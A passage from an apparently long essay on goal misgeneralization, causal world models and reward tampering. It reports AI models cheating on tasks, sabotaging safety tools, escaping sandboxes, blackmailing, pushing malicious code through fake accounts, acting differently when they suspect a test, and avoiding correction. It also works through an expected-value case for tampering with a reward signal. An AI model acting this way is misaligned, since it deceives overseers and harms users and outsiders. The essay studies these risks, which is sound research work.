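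The control suggests that the model learned something about the writer's character as well as about code. The examples fit "write insecure code" and "harm the user" equally well, much as the coin levels fit two goals. The result is probably better described as a change in general disposition than as a new goal, since the model gave malicious answers only some of the time and they did not serve any one plan. A false belief does not explain these answers either.

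Rewarding a shortcut can lead to broader misbehavior in a similar way. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about a model trained in real coding environments. After learning to cheat on its tasks, the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. In the paper, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehavior, even though the model still cheated. The reward and the shortcut stayed the same, so the difference came from what the shortcut implied in context.

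Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also offered advice on building bioweapons. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

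This is the clearest example here of a wrong goal, because the goal of getting a high score explains a wide range of otherwise unrelated actions. The case begins with a badly specified reward that reinforced cheating. Goal misgeneralization begins when the model attacks systems that had no part in its training.

The real incidents are harder to classify. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed them mainly to a wrong belief, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Its researchers then reran the models from points within the transcripts and, in some reruns, changed the evidence the models saw. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

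| Model | Its conclusion about the target | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite strong signs that it was real | Clearer signs of reality barely changed its actions, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Internal research model | Simulated at first, then real, at which point it stopped | It usually continued the attack |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | It attacked significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

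If a false belief caused an action, correcting the belief should prevent the action. By this standard, Opus 4.7 comes closest to having acted on a false belief, about what it had permission to do. It was also careless, since it hardly ever questioned that belief. Mythos 5 looks more like it had the wrong goal, in Shah and colleagues' behavioural sense, because it competently pursued "solve the exercise" when the designers intended "solve the exercise without harming outsiders".

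Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation seems to have come partly from its drive to finish the task. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the individual results of its actions without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model had also noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Even so, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight.

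The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain these runs.

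Milder cases also occur outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around a web tool's limits. Other models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

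Evading a limit to finish a task suggests that the model's goal omits the limit. But the model may have submitted the form because it mistakenly believed the website was part of a test, so the action alone doesn't show which error it made. The behaviour appears in more than one company's tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* classifies more than 100 solutions from its own evaluations as cheating.

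A training setup could easily produce a goal of this kind. In a sealed environment, "solve the exercise" and "solve it without harming outsiders" earn the same reward because there are no outsiders to harm. In the notation of the coin game, *p* is zero, so the return gap is zero. But faulty rewards may also have contributed. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for cheating, broken tasks or other problems. Anthropic also looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

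Another argument is that wrong goals will explain a shrinking share of failures. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Says AI Is Too Stupid to Be Dangerous. Critics Disagree* (2026) describes a paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, which divides models' errors into bias (systematic errors in one direction) and variance (inconsistent errors). As tasks got harder and chains of reasoning longer, inconsistent errors came to dominate.

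That is somewhat reassuring about long autonomous work, but a growing share of inconsistent errors doesn't show that systematic errors have become rare. Mythos 5 kept pursuing its exercise through a long series of obstacles, which is hard to describe as incoherent. But Anthropic selected that transcript for its severity, and incoherent runs are less likely to end in a successful break-in.

### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

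If examples of good behaviour fit several goals, a developer can add an explanation of why the behaviour is good. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where instructions run out. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods for these values and will publish results later. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that OpenAI concedes its models don't yet fully follow the document.

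Explaining the reasons behind training examples is probably the closest current equivalent to teaching a system the intended structure of its task. Alice's restaurant bookings fit two goals equally well because they don't vary in a way that would distinguish between the goals. The sentence "Alice likes restaurants because she can relax there with friends" favours one goal and suggests what should change during a pandemic.

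Lampinen and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. In their training data, several features of an object always occurred together, so an agent could not tell from correct choices alone which one mattered. Agents that also learned from explanations in words could generalise correctly when the features no longer occurred together. This is direct evidence that reasons help in an ambiguous task, but the explanations were accurate and concerned simple features like shape and colour.

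Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from more capable models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. The training also rewarded good behaviour directly, so the principles may not explain the whole drop. The models also often recognised that they were being tested, which itself made them behave better.

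An explanation helps only if it is attached to the right examples. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers. He argues that if honesty, caution and the user's wishes all favour the same reply, a model can learn to give that reply without learning which value should prevail when they conflict. Like levels with the coin at the end, such examples can show that a behaviour is right but provide little evidence about why.

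One new rule directly addresses the problem of inferring the context by requiring OpenAI's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. Suppose a model assigns probability *p* to its target being real and weighs the benefit of an action against *p* times the harm. If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, the model goes ahead whenever *p* is below 5 percent. A model strongly inclined to finish its task may reason its way to such a low estimate, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Under the rule, the model has to act as if *p* were 1, whatever its estimate.

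Treating every exercise as real resembles restricting a predictor to stable features, and it has a similar drawback, because the model may refuse harmless exercises.

The analogy with causal structure is limited in three ways. An experiment can check whether moving a coin changes the reward in a game, but the reasons developers state are claims that may be incomplete or wrong. Values can also conflict, and no experiment can determine how much help to give up for more caution. Finally, a model interprets every explanation using concepts it already has. If its concept of harm leaves out some people or kinds of damage, it will also leave them out when it interprets an explanation that relies on the word "harm".

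### Does any test contain the shift that matters?

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in simulated scenarios. Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says newer models no longer show it. If that is right, optimists can cite it as progress, because training overrode a pattern the model had absorbed from its pretraining data.

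When Anthropic recreated the misconfigured cybersecurity exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour also reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. These results support the view that models learn something more general than a list of forbidden actions.

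Doubters reply that a capable model can often tell a test from real use. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the recreated exercise. On a real network they might behave better, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains why the newer models improved.

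Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the tasks it classifies as tests and in 20 percent of the rest. If it classifies 90 percent of evaluations but only 10 percent of real tasks as tests, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of about 3 percent, while the rate in real use will be about 18 percent. More evaluations of the same kind would make the measurement more precise without bringing it closer to 18 percent.

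A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. It tends to make the model more careful if the test appears to be about its ethics. In a hacking exercise, though, believing that nothing is real can make an attack seem harmless. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction for awareness.

Developers have acknowledged this problem for some time. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised it was being tested in each of three extreme scenarios. Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

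Researchers also keep finding problems in new scenarios after older problems have been fixed. In follow-up simulations to the blackmail tests, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding changes to code and coaching a person who was supposed to act independently. In some cases, the agents acted on their own motives against the user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. This weakens the claim that the earlier fix generalized fully. However, the researchers designed the new scenarios to find failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

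Developers can know that a model has a tendency without knowing what it will lead to. Before Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported that its predecessor, Mythos Preview, probably had no dangerous coherent goals but was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to complete its work. That description also fits the PyPI incident quite well, but the testing before release had missed how far a model would go with ten or more hours and an open connection.

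The evidence supports the optimists on shifts that resemble something in the training data, and on correlates that fail often enough for someone to notice. For extreme shifts, it supports the doubters' point about testing more than it supports any prediction that models will fail. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. That should catch a repeat of the same failure, but the company could design the test only because the failure had already happened.

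## Whether knowing the causal structure settles the goal

Most of the systems in these experiments understood the causal structure of their tasks only partially at best. The pursuit premise is about a system that has learned that structure and has to act on it. Theory gives good reason to expect very robust agents to learn the structure, but the same theory suggests that learning it would not give them the intended goal.

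### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked whether an agent needs a causal model to cope with new domains. In their setup, the agent chooses a decision D, the utility U measures how well things turn out, and the remaining variables describe the environment, including parts the agent can't observe. Ordinary classification fits this setup, with the chosen label as the decision and a high utility for a correct one.

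New domains arise through local interventions. Each one replaces a variable's value *v* with *f*(*v*), where the rule *f* does not depend on any other variable. It might fix the value, add a constant or turn every yes into a no. A mixture applies one intervention with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*. The agent meets a regret bound δ if, for every such intervention or mixture σ,

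E[U | agent's policy, σ] ≥ E[U | best policy, σ] − δ.

Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all tasks of this kind, anyone who knows what the agent would do under every σ can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that directly or indirectly influence the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much another one varies but never its average. The reconstruction is exact when δ is zero. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and the reconstruction may miss some weak causal links.

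They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to calculate the best policy for any intervention and any utility that depends on the modelled variables. A slightly inaccurate model gives a policy with only a little regret. A causal world model is therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness.

"Model" has a weak meaning here. The agent's choices contain the same information as a causal model, but the theorem does not show that a network stores this information in one place or uses it to plan.

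### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

A small example shows how the proof works. Its numbers come from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, but are applied here to a person called Alice. Her assistant books either a restaurant or a video call, and scores 1 if the booking matches what she wants and 0 otherwise. When no infection is going round, she wants a restaurant 70 percent of the time. An observer doesn't know this figure, but can describe situations to the assistant and see what it books.

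The observer describes a mixture. With probability *q* there is no outbreak, and otherwise Alice is abroad and certainly wants a call. The assistant knows *q* but not which of the two is the case. Its expected scores are

restaurant: 0.7*q*

call: 0.3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.7*q*.

The assistant should book a restaurant when *q* = 1 and a call when *q* = 0. The best choice changes at *q* = 5/7 (about 0.71), where the two scores are equal. If the unknown probability is *p*, the change happens at *q* = 1/(2*p*), so an observer who sees it at 5/7 can calculate that *p* is 0.7.

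A similar test shows that Alice wants a restaurant only 10 percent of the time during an outbreak, compared with 70 percent under normal conditions. Because the observer set the outbreak by intervention, this difference means that outbreaks influence what she wants. In a larger graph, the proof starts with the variables that directly determine the utility and works backwards through their causes.

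If an imperfect assistant may lose up to 0.05 in expected score, it could switch anywhere between *q* = 0.68 and *q* = 0.75, so the observer can only place *p* between 0.67 and 0.74. The observer could still detect the effect of an outbreak, but not an influence that only changed the probability from 0.70 to 0.68.

### Told shifts, fixed goals and actions with consequences

The observer in this example tells the assistant what has changed, and the theorem also assumes that the agent is told. Richens and Everitt point out that known shifts are easier to handle than unknown ones, so an agent facing unknown shifts needs all the knowledge it would need for known ones. But knowledge that is enough for known shifts may not be enough for unknown ones. An assistant with a perfect causal model could still book the wrong evening because nobody had told it about the outbreak.

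*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) deals with shifts that the planner isn't told about. The planner assigns probabilities to combinations of world state and domain, and updates them as it goes. The paper proves that, over a limited number of steps, the value of a plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on. Such a planner could infer that an outbreak had begun if outbreaks were among the domains it considered.

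The theorem also assumes that the agent's utility is fixed and that the observer knows it. Suppose the assistant valued a successful restaurant evening at 1.2 instead of 1. It would then switch at *q* = 0.65, and an observer who assumed equal values would conclude that Alice wants restaurants 77 percent of the time. On paper, the observer could find the mistake by setting Alice's wishes directly, since the assistant would start to prefer restaurants when the chance that she wanted one reached 45 percent instead of 50. But nobody can set a real person's wishes at will.

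If the assistant wanted only to book restaurants, whatever Alice preferred, booking one would always be its best choice. An assistant with this proxy goal could have zero regret by its own standard in every domain without knowing anything about what causes what. Richens and Everitt exclude such tasks because an agent that can do the same thing everywhere has nothing to learn.

Their proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment variables that the utility depends on. This leaves out most of reinforcement learning, though they expected the result to extend. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed the restriction. One of its examples is an agent that runs a sprinkler to keep the grass wet without wasting water, where the decision affects the utility largely through its effect on the grass.

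The workshop version of the extension also has demanding conditions, since the agent must act optimally and the observer must already know the utility, the variables and the immediate effects of the agent's decision. For a task with many steps, the agent's choices over two consecutive steps are enough to recover the causal graph, but only if the rules of the environment stay the same. Otherwise the graph may be true only temporarily. For example, a graph recovered from two days in the rainy season would suggest that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, because the rain has already soaked the ground.

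### Why the tabular results don't contradict the theorem

In Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, models that used every feature beat models restricted to causes. This does not contradict the proof that robust agents must learn causal structure, because each task tested only one shift, while the theorem, like the worst-case guarantee for causal predictors, covers an enormous set of shifts.

The diabetes task had 25 inputs. If each were a yes-or-no variable, it would allow four local interventions: leave it alone, flip it, set it to yes, or set it to no. That gives about a quadrillion combinations, not counting mixtures of them. A predictor can do well in one fairly mild new domain and still be far from low regret across all of these. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned some of the causal structure, but not all of it.

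Having a causal model is also different from using only causal features. In the invented towns, an agent with a causal model would use blood pressure readings in towns A and B, but ignore them in town C once it knew that treatment had made them uninformative. Nastl and Hardt tested only fixed strategies, which always or never use such readings, so their results are evidence against discarding symptoms but provide little evidence about the value of knowing that they are symptoms.

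The theorem is also compatible with the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, because a network can encode causal relationships without being given a graph. In those experiments, models without an explicit causal graph predicted as well as models with one when both had the same data and all variables were observed.

### The discovery problem inside every transfer problem

The theorem also implies a limit on training. If an agent must learn the causal structure to be robust, and that structure can't be learned from the training data, then no method can produce a robust agent from those data. Richens and Everitt describe this as a hidden causal discovery problem within domain adaptation.

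Suppose the records from town A cover only diabetes and hypertension. Diabetes affects 29 percent of people with hypertension and 6 percent of the rest, or 12 percent overall. These figures fit a graph in which diabetes causes hypertension and the reverse graph equally well. Then a new drug eliminates hypertension. If hypertension causes diabetes, the share of people with diabetes will fall to 6 percent, but if diabetes causes hypertension, it will stay at 12 percent. A predictor has to output one of these figures, and more records from town A won't help determine which is correct without extra assumptions about the form of the relationship.

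Data from a new domain can help a learner infer causal direction even without labels. Suppose something raises the diabetes rate to 20 percent without directly affecting blood pressure. The share of people with hypertension will rise from 25 to 28 percent if diabetes causes hypertension, but will stay at 25 percent if hypertension causes diabetes. The learner can infer the direction from blood pressure alone, as long as it knows that the change began with diabetes.

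Causal structure is harder to learn from raw sensor data. In one part of their study, Ghosh and colleagues gave models correlated, low-level distance readings. They concluded that learning robust causal representations from such sensors is practically intractable when interventions are scarce. The research group Causal Incentives (2024) is more hopeful in its slides on the theorem, concluding that varied training domains give an agent an incentive to learn a causal model. Both conclusions can be right, since the incentive helps only if the agent has the data to learn that model.

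### One causal model serves any goal

Suppose training succeeds and the agent has an accurate causal model. The converse theorem counts against the pursuit premise, because it holds for any utility. Knowing how outbreaks change what Alice wants is as useful to an assistant trying to fill restaurants as to one trying to please her. Richens and Everitt suggest that this generality might explain how agents with narrow training become broadly competent. Ceriscioli and Mohan show that, under certain conditions, the causal model recovered from one robust agent is enough to derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

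Better causal knowledge can therefore make a wrong goal more damaging, as it does for the planner with a biased reward model that Ngo and colleagues describe. Suppose the assistant's goal is to get restaurant bookings, but Alice would rather have a call on 90 percent of evenings during the outbreak. With a crude model of her, the assistant persuades her to go to a restaurant on a fifth of those evenings. With a good model, it can predict which arguments will persuade her, and it succeeds on three fifths. The better model thus raises unwanted restaurant visits from 18 to 54 percent of all evenings.

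Defenders of causal methods can reasonably reply that overseers could use a causal model to check whether an agent's plan amounts to manipulation. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, deception, manipulation and intent that require a causal model of the situation. Richens and Everitt argue that a sufficiently robust agent must contain such a model, and that people could extract it from the agent's behaviour. This would be valuable if it worked outside small examples. But an agent that can recognise manipulation may use that ability either to avoid manipulating people or to get better at it.

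Ngo and colleagues explain why understanding what developers want would not lead a system to adopt the same goals. The training algorithm, rather than the system, determines those goals by selecting whatever gives a low training loss and suits the algorithm's built-in biases. These biases may favour simple goals, but there is no particular reason to expect them to favour good ones. Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb is that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal is correlated with reward.

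They allow that a system might learn several goals at once, and that the good ones might restrain the bad. But they worry about small errors in the good goals. A system that wants both to be honest and to make as much money as possible will, if it is inventive enough, find schemes that it considers honest but we don't.

### The nearest cause of a reward is the record of it

Up to now, "the causal structure" has meant the structure the designers had in mind. A learner that looks for the causes of its reward may find something else. Suppose Alice rates each evening, software stores the rating, and the training algorithm uses the stored number as the reward:

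evening suits Alice → high rating → stored number → reward

Everything on this chain causes reward, but only the stored number does so directly. Changing the number without changing the evening changes the reward, while spoiling the evening without changing the number does not. The number is also the best predictor. If Alice's ratings reflect her enjoyment 95 percent of the time, predictions based on her enjoyment are wrong 5 percent of the time, while those based on the stored number are never wrong. The number is also the most stable feature, because how politely people rate may vary from place to place, while the step from stored number to reward is the same everywhere.

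Methods that look for direct causes, accurate predictors, or relationships that hold in every domain would therefore all select the record. This is a serious problem for the separation premise, which assumes that the wrong goal is only a correlate. The coin and the wall were easier to tell apart in principle because only the coin was a cause.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, apply this to an idealised advanced agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. People send the agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and it has to work out what. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that suspects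 its reward comes from its camera detecting a smile, whatever the person feels.

A designer might try to refute the suspicion that the stored rating is what counts by deliberately storing some wrong ratings and then rewarding the agent according to how Alice really felt. But the corrected reward also has to reach the agent as a signal, so the agent can conclude that the corrected number is what counts.

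The agent may try tampering even if it thinks tampering probably won't work. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step by doing its job, would earn 1 per step by controlling the signal, and has 10,000 steps left. It puts the chance that controlling the signal would work at only 1 percent. It loses at most 0.9 by testing this for one step, while the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, so an agent that maximises expected reward will run the test.

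This calculation also helps explain several remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss. If the agent considers only ten steps, the expected gain is about 0.01, which is too small to justify the test. This is the idea behind myopia, which makes an agent care only about the near future. A risk-averse agent might avoid the test because it could go badly. An imitator has no reason to try the test because it doesn't maximise reward. Quantilization makes an agent choose at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best, and inverse reinforcement learning has it infer people's goals from their behaviour. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about these approaches.

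The argument assumes that the agent thinks of the possibility, takes it seriously enough, can interfere with the signal, would lose little by trying, and chooses its actions by their expected reward. In The Decoder, the authors went further and wrote that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent could take over its reward signal and leave everyone alone, so this claim also assumes that the agent would see people as a threat to the signal and be able to overpower them.

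### Designs that remove the reason to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier analysis by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), is more optimistic about design. It distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers want. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. In a causal diagram, such an event must lie on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. The agent has no reason to tamper if no such path exists, and may or may not have a reason if one does.

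Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the observed reward for rocks and for diamonds. The settings start out reversed, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. They change to the correct values if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also flip them by standing on certain squares.

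Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. The last column of the table gives the intended reward per step once everything is in place.

| What the agent maximises | What it does | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | −1 |
| Its current reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks | −2 |
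| Its current reward function, ignoring that effect | Lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | +1 |
| The intended reward, which it learns about from the user | Goes straight to the user, then collects the diamond | +1 |

The middle two agents judge every imagined future by their current reward function, so flipping the settings would not make any future look better. The agent in the second row takes into account that a correction would change what it does later, so it avoids being corrected. The agent in the third row wrongly plans as if it would go on following its current function, so it has no reason to avoid the user. Here the better behaved agent is the one that leaves a real causal link out of its plans, which counts against the idea that safety comes from learning the causal structure more completely.

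The guarantees hold only if, among other conditions, the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world. If other agents could read an agent's reward function, for example, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. An agent that learns the intended reward from a user also relies on its designers to specify how the user's statements relate to what the user wants, and it cannot check this against any reward it observes. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It might also pursue information too eagerly, for instance by forcibly interrogating the user.

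Everitt and colleagues also note that nobody can identify tampering from an ordinary description of the environment. To the agent, the squares that change the settings are like any others. They count as tampering only because the designers regard them as part of the reward function and have conditions in mind, such as not walking around the user. An agent could therefore know every causal fact about the grid and still need information from people about which route to a high reward was the intended one.

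### Would a trained agent aim at the signal?

Both analyses assume an agent that maximises what its design specifies, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly set aside the case where a trained network develops a goal of its own. The usual objection concerns that case, and Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists among its topics whether such systems really optimise reward. An agent trained by reinforcement learning need not have any concept of reward, and the coin agent's habit of going right is very different from wanting a high score.

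The objection is valid but limited. If an agent can influence the record during training only by doing its job, then aiming at Alice's enjoyment and aiming at the stored number earn the same return. The return gap is zero, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer either goal.

Ratings and enjoyment sometimes differ, and then the agent that secures the rating gets the reward. If that happens on 5 percent of evenings and an agent that cares only about enjoyment misses the reward each time, the return gap is 0.05 in favour of the wrong goal. In the coin game, a gap of about 0.01 in favour of the right goal was enough to change the agent's behaviour substantially. Results from a small game are weak evidence about large models, but they suggest that fairly rare errors in the reward could matter.

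Ngo and colleagues add that an agent able to reason about its own training could learn to aim at the feedback mechanism under any reward function, because tampering increases the reward whatever it was meant to measure. The large model that Anthropic trained in environments that allowed cheating did go on to tamper with its reward, which shows that the outcome is possible in a large language model. But the training had rewarded cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how likely the same goal would be if the rewards were sound and the model couldn't reach the record.
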